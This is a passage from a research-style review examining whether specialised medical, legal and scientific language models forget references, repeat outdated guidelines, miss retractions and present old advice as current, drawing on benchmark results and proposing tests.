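Researchers could easily mistake chance variation in a model's answers for severe forgetting. Suppose the base model can name each paper in a group only half the time. If researchers class the papers it names on a single try as known, an unchanged model would fail on about half of those at the next try. They would therefore need to retest the base model with fresh prompts and count as damage only losses beyond those in the retest.

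For papers that the base model can recall but the specialised model no longer can, a follow-up test could ask each model to pick the real title from among several convincing fakes. If the specialised model does this as reliably as the base model, the training has probably made the reference harder to recall without erasing it, as in Ghosal's experiments. If it can't, the training is more likely to have erased the reference.

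Losses concentrated among rarely cited papers in the model's own specialty would support the damage view and match Kaplan's formula. If the model still recalled the papers it knew before specialisation and still didn't know the others, the lower CiteVal scores would have to come from list length, refusals and other changes in how the models respond. The experiment requires no new training because researchers can download both models in all seven pairs.

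## Whether specialised models hold more outdated guidance

There is good reason to expect a medical model to give more current advice than a general one. After the base model's training ended, its developers trained it further on medical journals, which publish new trials and guidelines. But the medical literature also contains the old version of each recommendation and years of articles that cite it, so training on it might instead reinforce outdated guidance.

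To find out which happens, researchers need to ask a specialised model and its base questions whose answers differ between the old and new guidance. Each response can then match the current guidance, the superseded guidance or neither. Researchers need to count the responses that match neither separately, because a model that knows little medicine will make many mistakes that have nothing to do with old sources. Among released medical models, the only pair with published closed-book results of this kind seems to be Google's MedGemma 4B and its base, Gemma 3 4B.

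### Cochrane verdicts that changed

Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the topics more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them, about a third. Those 512 make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA. Two annotators checked all the verdicts in MedChangeQA by hand and corrected any errors.

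One question was whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take antimalarial drugs where malaria is common. In 2006 Cochrane found very little direct evidence either way, but by 2019 it considered the practice beneficial. GPT-4o and Mistral 24B gave the 2019 conclusion. Llama 3.3 answered that research does not support the practice. Vladika and colleagues call that answer outdated, but it is wrong and matches neither of Cochrane's conclusions.

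They asked eight models the questions closed-book. Two of the models were specialised through continued pretraining on biomedical papers: PMC-LLaMA 13B, which extends Llama 2, and BioMistral 7B, which extends an early Mistral model.

| Model | Answers giving the outdated verdict | Recall of old verdicts | Recall of latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (specialised) | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
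| BioMistral 7B (specialised) | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |

The specialised models gave the outdated verdict at rates in the middle of the general models' range, which was 32.0% to 40.6%. Those rates are also close to the 33% or so expected from picking at random among the three verdicts. With only 512 questions, chance can move a result by about four points in either direction.

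Cautious models also look more outdated than they are on this measure. The most common change was from too little evidence to a clear answer, so the old verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions. A model that always gave that verdict would score as 46% outdated even if it had memorised none of the old reviews, while one that always said "supported" would score 30%. The prompts may have added to the problem, because one of the three, apparently the one for PMC-LLaMA, told the model to say so if it thought there was not enough evidence.

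The recall columns are a fairer guide. Recall is the share of questions with a given verdict that the model got right, and the table averages it over the three verdicts. A model whose answers don't depend on the question will average 33.3%, however much it favours one verdict. PMC-LLaMA's average recall was 5.5 points higher on the old verdicts than on the latest ones, a larger gap than for any general model except Qwen. BioMistral's gap was only 1.7 points, smaller than the gaps for four of the six general models. On the latest verdicts, seven of the eight models were within three points of the 33.3% expected from guessing, so most of them had barely learned the current verdicts.

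Vladika and colleagues did not test Llama 2 or the original Mistral 7B, so their results cannot show what the biomedical training changed. The results do suggest that seeing a newer review is not enough to prevent outdated answers. The specialised models had probably seen the new conclusions as well as the old, because PubMed, which supplied part of both models' training text, includes the abstracts of all the Cochrane reviews. The exceptions are the last few reviews, which came out after PMC-LLaMA's release in August 2023.

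The two specialised models do differ from the general models in how often they name their sources. Across all 16,501 questions, PMC-LLaMA mentioned Cochrane in 2,344 answers and BioMistral in 2,067. The most for any general model was 901, and GPT-4o mentioned it only twice. Nobody counted how many of the reviews they named had since gone out of date, but an outdated conclusion is more persuasive when it is attributed to Cochrane.

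### Successive versions of a guideline

Clinical guidelines allow a sharper test, because two versions of a guideline often make different concrete recommendations. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used them to build TempoMed-Bench, the benchmark presented in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They started with about 23,000 articles in the PubMed Central archive that looked like guidelines. A language model picked out those issued by professional societies and traced their earlier versions, which gave 3,411 guideline histories. Where the full text of both versions was available, a model extracted points on which they disagreed, and a second model checked those points.

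This left 721 differences, and the researchers made a multiple-choice question from each. Each question has five options: the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible treatments or tests that belong to neither version, and "I don't know". They gave each model every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

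The raw share of older answers is hard to compare across models because some chose "I don't know" far more often than others. It is more useful to look only at the answers that chose one of the two versions:

older share = older / (current + older)

For Gemma 3 4B, this is 22.65 / (58.16 + 22.65) = 28.0%. For MedGemma 4B it is 24.97 / (60.10 + 24.97) = 29.4%, and for GPT-5 it is 15.05 / (70.69 + 15.05) = 17.6%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other models.

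| Model | Current | Older | Neither version | Don't know | Older share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 28.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 55.4% | 24.3% | 17.9% | 1.5% | 30.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 14.4% |
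| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 17.6% |

(The remaining answers were invalid.)

MedGemma 4B and its base model, Gemma, differ by 1.3 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 721 questions. MedGemma chose the two irrelevant options four points less often than Gemma, and chose the current version 1.9 points more often and the older version 2.3 points more often. If the pattern is real, medical training made the model better at recognising genuine recommendations but no better at telling which one is in force, which would mean both expectations were partly right. The newer MedGemma 1.5 did no better, and chose the current version less often than Gemma did.

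MedGemma 27B has a lower share of old-version answers, but Guan and colleagues did not test the general Gemma model of the same size. MedGemma 27B also replied "I don't know" to almost a quarter of the questions, and these may include the ones on which it would otherwise have chosen the old version.

All the models preferred the current version by a wide margin. The highest older share was 33.6%, for Llama 3.2 3B, and a model with no preference would have a share of 50%. However, the question gives the year of the current guideline, a strong hint that most patients and many doctors would not think to include.

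### Whether the models know when advice applied

In a second test, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. They suggest that the models may have forgotten the earlier guidance during training. The models may instead retain it but fail to use the date, since a model that kept choosing the current recommendation would also get these questions wrong. This weakness matters less to a patient than to someone judging whether a 2015 treatment decision was sound at the time.

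They looked at dates more closely in guidelines with exactly two versions. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the model agreed with the old recommendation, and separately with the new one, according to the most recent guideline at that time. Correct answers would agree with the old recommendation until the year of the update and with the new one from then on.

The models almost never followed the correct pattern. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8% and MedGemma 4B in none. MedGemma agreed with both statements in every year in 52.7% of cases, compared with 14.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and none for GPT-5. MedGemma kept to the old recommendation throughout in only 1.8% of cases.

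MedGemma accepted both old and new guidance in this test, even when they conflicted, rather than favouring the old. However, the percentages imply only about 55 cases. The test also did not include Gemma 3 4B, so the result may have nothing to do with the medical training, since some small models agree with almost anything.

A related benchmark, ChronoEvo, tests how models respond when they are given the new guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built it from TempoMed-Bench's guideline histories in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models an old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline and asked for the revised recommendation. An answer counted as complete only if it included every clinically important part of the change.

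MedGemma 4B gave a complete answer for 53.8% of the 1,709 revisions, the general-purpose Gemma 3 12B for 55.1% and MedGemma 27B for 60.4%. On the looser test of whether the answer was clinically correct, Gemma 3 12B scored 86.0% and the two medical models scored 81.9% and 82.6%. The three models are all different sizes, so the results don't isolate the effect of medical training, but they show no sign of a large effect in either direction.

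### Knowing less about recent guidance

Both closed-book benchmarks also show that models do worse on newer material. In MedRevQA, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. In TempoMed-Bench, accuracy fell steadily as the year of the current guideline increased. If the training cutoff were the only limit, one might expect accuracy to stay level until the cutoff and then drop sharply.

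Lower accuracy on recent guidelines does not by itself show that a model prefers old advice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about guidelines from 2012 and chooses the current version 70 times, the older one 20 times and something else 10 times. On 100 questions about guidelines from 2023, it chooses the current version 50 times, the older one 14 times and something else 36 times. Its accuracy is 20 points lower on the 2023 guidelines, but it is no more likely to choose the older version over the current one, because the older version makes up 22% of the answers that chose either version in both sets.

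The distinction affects how a developer should fix the problem. A model that has never learned the new recommendation needs to get it through training or search. A model that has learned both versions and picks the wrong one may need help identifying which is newer, and more text about the new recommendation might not be enough. To tell which problem a model has, researchers would need the older share for each guideline year as well as the accuracy.

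Newer general models still give outdated guidance. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They found substantive clinical changes in 140 US topics and wrote 630 patient scenarios in which the right recommendation depends on those changes. Without search, seven Gemini models followed the updated recommendation in 70.9% of scenarios on average, and often gave the superseded one instead.

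The figure of 70.9% is also surprisingly high for guidance this new, because many of the models probably finished training before the revisions came out. One likely explanation is that guidelines tend to follow their evidence by a year or more, so a model can learn from the trials what a guideline will later recommend. This would also help explain why accuracy in TempoMed-Bench does not drop sharply at the cutoff.

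Within the Gemini family, scores rose with model size and across successive generations of the larger models. Developers often build specialised models on a base that is already a generation or two old. If a medical model gives more outdated advice than the latest general model, the age of its base could be the whole reason.

### When the answer key is out of date

Medical models score poorly on MedGUIDE, which looks like strong evidence that they follow guidelines badly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MedGUIDE* from 55 decision trees in the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. They had language models write patient cases that follow each path through a tree. The model under test must then choose the next step from that tree's possible endpoints. Filtering for quality left 7,747 questions.

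All five medical models did badly, whatever their size. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models may have medical knowledge but reason poorly with it, and most of them are built on older models such as Llama 2. They did not test Llama 2, so they could not separate its weaknesses from the effect of the medical training.

Some of the answers in MedGUIDE's answer key are also out of date. NCCN revises its lung-cancer guideline four to six times a year, but the benchmark keeps the answers from the version its authors used. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare two parts of MedGUIDE with the latest guidance. The experts found that 92.2% of the answers were still right for liver cancer, whose guideline NCCN revises less often, but only 43.8% were for non-small-cell lung cancer, the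 most common type of lung cancer.

Correct answers about lung-cancer staging can become outdated when the rules change. One example is a patient with a 3.5-centimetre tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side, but not to distant organs. Under the staging rules in force until the end of 2024, the cancer is stage IIIA, and drug treatment followed by surgery is an expected option. The current rules distinguish spread to one group of nodes from spread to several, and put the same patient in stage IIIB, for which doctors commonly use chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. A test scored against the old rules would mark stage IIIB as wrong.

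Huang and colleagues saw the effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on 2,530 exercises based on the 2026 NCCN guidelines. They tested it on MedGUIDE and on SEER-Bench, their own set of 1,992 staging cases drawn from American cancer registries and checked against current guidance. They tried four exercise formats, and the scores below are for the most successful one, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers.

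| Test | State of the answer key | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | 92.2% still current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | 43.8% still current | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| SEER-Bench, liver cancer | Current | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| SEER-Bench, lung cancer | Current | 44.8% | 58.4% |

The model's scores improved wherever the answer key was current and fell by nearly ten points where most of the key was outdated. Somebody who saw only the MedGUIDE lung-cancer score would conclude that the training had failed. The other three training formats also lowered that score. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the one exception was fill-in-the-blank exercises, which raised the model's MedGUIDE lung score from 36.4% to 42.4%. Updating a model therefore does not always lower its score on an outdated key.

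Some of the drop may reflect new errors rather than more current knowledge. A model with perfect knowledge of current guidance would score about 44% on the lung questions, but the updated Qwen scored 23%, so it must have missed many answers that were still right. A model could also get better at staging, which SEER-Bench tests, while getting worse at choosing the next step in care, which MedGUIDE tests.

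The same arithmetic makes very high scores suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85.1% on the lung questions. Since only 43.8% of the answers marked correct are still current, it must have given a superseded answer to at least 41% of the questions. This may reflect the questions more than Gemini, because the options all come from the old decision tree and may not include the current recommendation. A model that can choose only between old answers might still give current advice when a doctor asks an open question.

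The test also included two large medical models, MediTron-70B and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. MediTron scored 23.6% on the lung questions, almost the same as the updated Qwen. Up-to-date knowledge is unlikely to explain this score, because MediTron also scored low on the liver questions (56.3%), where the answer key is sound. On SEER-Bench as a whole, MediTron scored 58.1% and HuatuoGPT 60.2%, only slightly above the 57.6% of the original Qwen3-4B, a general model with about a seventeenth of their weights. The comparison included neither medical model's base model, so it is unclear how much of this result comes from medical training and how much from the models' age.

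The other benchmarks will also go out of date. MedChangeQA's "latest" verdicts stop at January 2024. TempoMed-Bench relies on guidelines with open full text, and some of its "current" versions date from as early as 2008. A medical society may since have published a replacement that the archive does not hold, and a model that answered from the replacement could be marked wrong.

### Overruled cases

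In law, a decision becomes outdated when a court overrules it, meaning that courts should no longer follow it, or when a higher court reverses it on appeal. Lawyers must therefore check that any case they cite is still "good law". *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved problem. Its search tool for defence lawyers therefore searches earlier briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases, rather than searching all case law directly.

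Most tests in this area measure how well a model reads a text it is given. In the overruling task of *LegalBench* (2023), a model sees an excerpt from a judgment and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five general-purpose models on a harder version, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. Each model received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and had to identify the case or cases that opinion overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. The other three ranged from 0.9% to 33.5%.

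Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. When the researchers swapped the cases and asked whether the older one had overruled the newer, both models correctly answered no every time. They could follow the order of the cases but often failed to identify that the later one had overruled the earlier.

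GPT-5 did worse on older legal opinions, the opposite of the pattern in medicine. It identified the overruled cases in 82.5% of opinions from 1954 onwards, but in only 35.3% of those from before 1882. There were just 17 of these early opinions, and the difference probably reflects how hard their old-fashioned language is to read, so it is weak evidence of what the model has memorised.

One test in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) comes closer to testing memory. The model must give the year a case was overruled from only its name and citation (1969 for *Whitney v. California*). No published study seems to compare a specialised legal model with its base on questions like this. Han and colleagues' work on Australian judgments, described earlier, tested whether models could name the right case, not whether they could tell if it had been overruled.

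### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is one that a journal has withdrawn, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Superseded guidance, by contrast, may have been the best advice available when it appeared. But the danger to the reader is similar, because a model that has learned a retracted paper's findings can still present them as valid evidence.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, to give language models the best chance of having learned about the retractions. All the retractions took place before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Thelwall gave three general-purpose models the title and abstract of each paper, without web access, and asked whether the journal had retracted it. The answer was wrongly no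 for 82% of the papers with GPT OSS 120B, 84% with Gemma 3 27B and 88% with DeepSeek R1 70B.

The models tended to recognise the same few retractions, so they were not guessing. They also rarely made false claims of retraction. Thelwall found 55 across tens of thousands of answers about the full text of papers that had not been retracted. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. One attributed the withdrawal of a paper on superconductivity to concerns about fabricated data, which conflicts with the journal's notice.

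Some of the failures may come from the wording of the task. The models often justified a "no" by saying that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied on that text rather than on their training. A different prompt might draw out more of what they had learned. But a user who asks for evidence on a treatment is unlikely to mention retraction, and Thelwall cites an earlier study suggesting that models may never take it into account unless prompted.

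Scientific models may be especially likely to miss retractions because their developers train them on large collections of papers. A retraction notice is often a short, separate document, so a quality filter could easily discard it while keeping the withdrawn paper. But training on journals might also expose a model to more notices than training mostly on web pages would. No published test seems to have compared the two kinds of model, although the 161 titles and abstracts given to Thelwall's three models could also be given to S1-Base and Qwen3.

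## Why outdated guidance is stated as if it were current

Outdated advice would do less harm if it came with a warning about its age. When Mistral recommended probiotics for premature babies, it gave the year of its source, 2014, but did not mention that a newer review might exist. Researchers have suggested several reasons why models leave out such warnings. Most training text does not show when a claim stopped being true, older findings have had longer to spread, and training on scientific papers may teach a model to sound certain. These explanations can all be true at once, and much of the evidence for them comes from outside medicine.

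### Text without dates

The sentence "there is too little evidence to recommend this treatment" reads the same whether the page is from 2006 or 2024. Next-word training requires a model to predict the sentence, but not to store the year with the claim.

Suppose that 80 passages in the training text give an old recommendation and 40 give the new one. A model that matches these frequencies will give the old recommendation a probability of about 67%. If it always writes the most likely words, it will state the old recommendation every time, and the reader won't see that the new one had a probability of about 33%. Now suppose every passage carries its year, and among the recent ones 5 give the old recommendation and 30 give the new one. A model that has learned to use the years will give the old recommendation a probability of only about 14% when asked about current guidance.

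Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested this idea on news. They took T5, an early Google model that fills in blanks, and trained it further on articles from 2010 to 2018. One version received each passage with its year in front, as in "year: 2014", and another received the same passages without it. They asked both versions to complete statements whose answers change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for.

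The dated version scored 29.6 out of 100 on facts from the training years, and the undated one scored 28.1. On facts from 2019 and 2020, the dated version scored 22.2 and the undated one 19.8. Asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated version named Janet Yellen, who had left the post the year before, and the dated version correctly named Jerome Powell. The gains in score are small, and the comparison may favour the dated version because the undated one apparently received no year in the test questions either.

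When Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the question from 2019 towards 2029, the confidence of the model trained with dates fell faster for answers that had changed before than for answers that had not. A medical model with this property would assign lower probabilities to its advice in a fast-moving field. But a reader would notice the drop only if the wording changed too.

A publication date is also only a rough guide to when a claim holds. Only about 3.9% of the sentences in the news articles mentioned a year from the training period, so the article's date had to serve for nearly all the rest. That is reasonable for news, but a medical article from 2024 may repeat advice from 2006, and a date stamp would then make the old advice look new.

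Later projects have tried other ways of building time into a model. *TiMoE* (2025) combines models trained on different periods and switches off those trained on data from after the question's date. On dated questions, it did about 3% better than general models of similar size that were given the year in their prompts, and it gave fewer outdated answers. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of scientific models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on papers, patents and web text available by the end of that year. This strictly limits how recent each model's knowledge can be, but the 2025 model still learns from undated claims made in earlier years. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source details such as the web address in news training text gave a modest gain on questions whose answers depend on location, and suggests trying the same with publication dates.

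A model's internal activity may also contain more information about whether an answer is out of date than its wording shows. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six chat models who led governments, coached teams, and chaired or owned organisations. They trained a probe on the models' internal activity to predict whether the answer had changed since the training cutoff. Depending on the model, the probe ranked a changed fact as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or likely correctness averaged between 49% and 56%, which is close to guessing. When a model named somebody who had left the post before its cutoff, its confidence was higher than for a typical correct answer 31% of the time.

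The probe has no information about who took over after the cutoff, but it can learn which posts change hands often. This explains only part of its success. On posts that had changed before, a formula using only that history scored 71% and the probe scored 91%. The probe also did better on facts that often appear with a date in a public training corpus (95%) than on facts that rarely do (78%), which fits the idea that dates in the text help. Elbadry and colleagues leave medical guidelines to future work. Guidelines change less often than football teams change coaches, so the signal might be weaker there.

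### Cutoffs that come early

A model's advice can already be years out of date at its stated training cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dated Data*, which defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned.

To find each model's effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts the text, on each version and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, an older public collection, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023.

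Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. New crawls of the web pick up many old copies of pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. Old versions of an article can therefore outnumber the latest one.

The gap is just as wide in some newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* and found that Llama 3.1 8B matched Wikipedia as it stood in May 2019 and OLMo 2 7B as it stood in September 2018, although both models have a stated cutoff of December 2023.

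They also tried a test based on grammar. They gave a model phrases such as "In 2021 there", varying the year, and looked for the first year after which the model was more likely to continue with "is" or "will" than with "was". Across 13 models, that year differed from the stated cutoff by an average of 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method. They conclude that verb tense is the better guide to when the training data ends.

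However, perplexity dates the content of particular articles, while tense dates the point at which the model stops writing in the past tense. If both results for OLMo 2 are right, the model could reproduce the 2018 version of an article in the present tense, as if it described 2023 or 2024. The same mismatch in medical text would produce old guidance worded as current.

Telling the model today's date may not help much. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model to take a year in its instructions. It then named the year they gave it 94.6% of the time, but used verb tenses that matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The researchers did not test whether its factual answers changed.

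Stated cutoffs can be wrong in other ways. OLMo 2's documentation gives a cutoff of December 2023, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the main part of the model's training corpus has no text from the US Federal Reserve's policy committee after November 2022. *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the likely cutoff of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at October 2023, two months before the stated one. A model's knowledge can also run a few months past its stated cutoff, even when the model denies having later knowledge, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

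None of these studies measured an effective cutoff for clinical guidance. Cheng's method would suit Cochrane reviews well because they have dated versions. Applying it to a medical model and its base model would show whether training on journals moves the effective cutoff forward. An early cutoff would explain why the guidance is outdated, but only partly why it is worded confidently.

### Older findings get repeated more often

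Old versions can also outnumber new ones in medical text. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, for the title of every Cochrane review in their dataset. The mean and median number of matches per title both fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews. Older reviews have had more time to spread to websites, news stories and later papers. If models learn best what appears most often in their training data, as they seem to with references, they should learn the old conclusion better than the new one.

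This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across years. Vladika and colleagues counted titles rather than conclusions, and a page may name an old review to report that it has been replaced. Cochrane also often keeps the same title when it updates a review, so a title count can't always separate the versions. They did not check whether models gave more outdated answers on the reviews with the most matches.

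OLMo 2, the model closest to these data, doesn't fit the explanation very well. Vladika and colleagues chose Dolma because they understood it to be OLMo 2's training corpus, yet in their test OLMo 2 recalled the old and the latest verdicts about equally well. Dolma may also be only an approximate match, because van Adrichem and colleagues list OLMo 2's training data as two other collections, olmo-mix and dolmino.

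To test how much repetition matters, researchers could invent several hundred guideline changes and train copies of a small model on them, with the old version appearing once, ten times or a hundred times for each appearance of the new one. For half of the copies, the training data would also include the date of each passage. The results would show how much repetition it takes for a model to give the old version instead of the new one, and whether dates can offset that repetition.

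### Whether specialised models sound surer

The explanations so far also apply to general models. The one particular to specialised models is that they pick up the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge to justify it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude from their tests that scientific models are less confident internally than general models but word their answers more assertively.

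They measured certainty with two scores. For linguistic certainty, a program rates how confident each sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6, and an answer's score is the average over its sentences. Token-probability certainty is the average log probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The table converts the mean scores back into probabilities, so 85% means the model typically gave its chosen token a probability of about 0.85. Each cell gives the base model first.

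| Specialised model | Linguistic certainty | Token-probability certainty | Surer wording, less sure internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 4.77 to 4.82 | 85% to 80% | Yes |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 4.78 to 4.75 | 89% to 84% | No, both fell |
| OpenScholar 8B | 4.79 to 4.79 | 70% to 69% | No, wording unchanged |
| S1-Base 8B | 4.85 to 4.91 | 91% to 87% | Yes |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 4.81 to 4.79 | 89% to 90% | No, the reverse |
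| S1-Base 32B | 4.83 to 4.85 | 86% to 90% | No, both rose |
| SciTulu 70B | 4.79 to 4.80 | 81% to 84% | No, both rose |

The conclusion holds in only two of the seven pairs. Token-probability certainty fell in all four pairs with 8 billion parameters or fewer and rose in all three larger ones. SciTulu, SciLitLLM and S1-Base each have pairs in both groups, so model size seems to matter more here than model family. Linguistic certainty rose in four pairs, fell in two and did not change significantly in OpenScholar's. The largest change was 0.06 points on a six-point scale, which few readers would notice.

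The overall conclusion comes from comparing all the scientific models with all the general ones, including the two Llama 2 chat models that have no specialised counterpart. Both of these have high token probabilities and comparatively cautious wording. Leaving them out cuts the gap in average token-probability certainty by more than half and the gap in linguistic certainty by more than a third.

The idea that models copy the style of papers doesn't fit the pairs neatly either. SciLitLLM and S1-Base both had continued pretraining on scientific papers, but SciLitLLM's wording became slightly less certain and S1-Base's became more certain. SciTulu had no such pretraining, and its wording also became more certain. Papers hedge a good deal, as Cochrane's conclusions show, so a model that copied their style closely might also pick up some caution.

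These scores were a poor test of whether a model shows the age of its advice. The prompt called for factual claims only and excluded the names of studies and the years of particular studies, which ruled out some of the most useful signals of age. Token probability partly reflects how many ways a sentence can be phrased. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that either score measures overclaiming. Even a real loss of internal confidence would be a poor warning, because token probability identified outdated facts no better than guessing in Elbadry's experiments.

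### References can hide age as well as reveal it

The answers Vladika and colleagues collected are more useful here because their prompts did not forbid references. They counted how many of each model's 16,501 answers contained certain words. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | "systematic review" | "meta-analysis" | "studies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (specialised) | 30% | 28% | 59% |
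| BioMistral 7B (specialised) | 24% | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 25% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 17% | 81% |
| Mistral 24B | 10% | 21% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3% | 6% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 5% | 43% |

The two specialised models mentioned systematic reviews and Cochrane more often than the other models did. An answer that mentions "a meta-analysis" may not identify a particular one. Vladika and colleagues report that many of the Cochrane reviews the models named were about a decade old, but do not say how many.

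GPT-4o, by contrast, used the word "studies" in 82% of its answers but hardly ever named Cochrane, instead using phrases such as "studies have shown". Vladika and colleagues think this comes from its final training on human preferences. Such phrases suggest that evidence supports the answer, but a reader cannot tell whether the studies date from 2004 or 2024.

Naming a source and its year is better because readers can look up the source and find the update. However, the citation also makes old advice more persuasive to readers who don't check it.

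### What a signal of age looks like

The children's antibiotics question shows how little a model would need to add. An answer that repeats the 2006 position without any sign of its age might read:

> There isn't enough good evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children.

The same answer with a date, a source year and a caution might read:

> A 2006 Cochrane review found too little good evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. My training data ends in about December 2023, and Cochrane may have updated this review, so I'd suggest checking the latest version before you decide.

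The second answer is still out of date, because by 2019 Cochrane had concluded that the antibiotics may help a little. But a parent can now see that the evidence is old, and could find the newer review in a minute or two.

Such signals can fail. A model may invent the source, or give a training cutoff years later than its effective cutoff for medical text. If it adds the same caution to everything, readers will soon skip it. A useful caution would appear mainly where the advice is likely to have changed. Elbadry's probe suggests that such targeting is possible, at least for facts about who holds a post. Flagging the fifth of questions whose answers the probe rated most likely to have changed caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 45% when flagging used the model's uncertainty about its first token.

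### How to test it directly

None of these studies measures whether specialised models or their base models indicate how old their guidance is. Huang and colleagues come fairly close. They warn that a model may back an obsolete recommendation with an overconfident explanation that makes the error hard to spot, and they grade the correctness of explanations as well as answers. MediTron-70B, for example, gave both the right cancer stage and a correct explanation in 49.5% of cases. But they do not grade whether the explanations show how old the guidance is.

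Researchers could test this directly by asking MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B open questions about the guideline changes in TempoMed-Bench, without mentioning a year. They would also ask questions on which the guidance has not changed. For each answer, they would record whether the recommendation is current, superseded or neither. They would separately record whether the answer gives a date for its information, the year of a source, or a caution that says what to check. A year would count only if it belonged to a real source that supports the answer.

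The main result would be a difference between two shares:

warning gap = share of superseded answers with a signal − share of current answers with a signal

Suppose one model warns that its guidance may be outdated in 80% of its superseded answers and 78% of its current ones. The gap is only two points, so its warnings are little more than a standard disclaimer. Another model that gives this warning in 40% of superseded answers and 5% of current ones has a gap of 35 points, so its warnings help the reader identify outdated guidance.

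The test would need many questions. On the multiple-choice version, each of these two models chose the older recommendation for about 165 to 180 of the 721 questions. With so few superseded answers, chance alone could produce a difference of around ten percentage points in how often the two models give a signal.

The results could also help to distinguish between the explanations. If repetition is the cause, superseded answers without a signal should be most common where the old recommendation appears far more often than the new one in the training text. Researchers could check this for a model with a public corpus. If specialised training teaches an assertive style, MedGemma should give fewer signals than Gemma even when both give the same superseded recommendation.

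## Whether retrieval or retraining keeps guidance current

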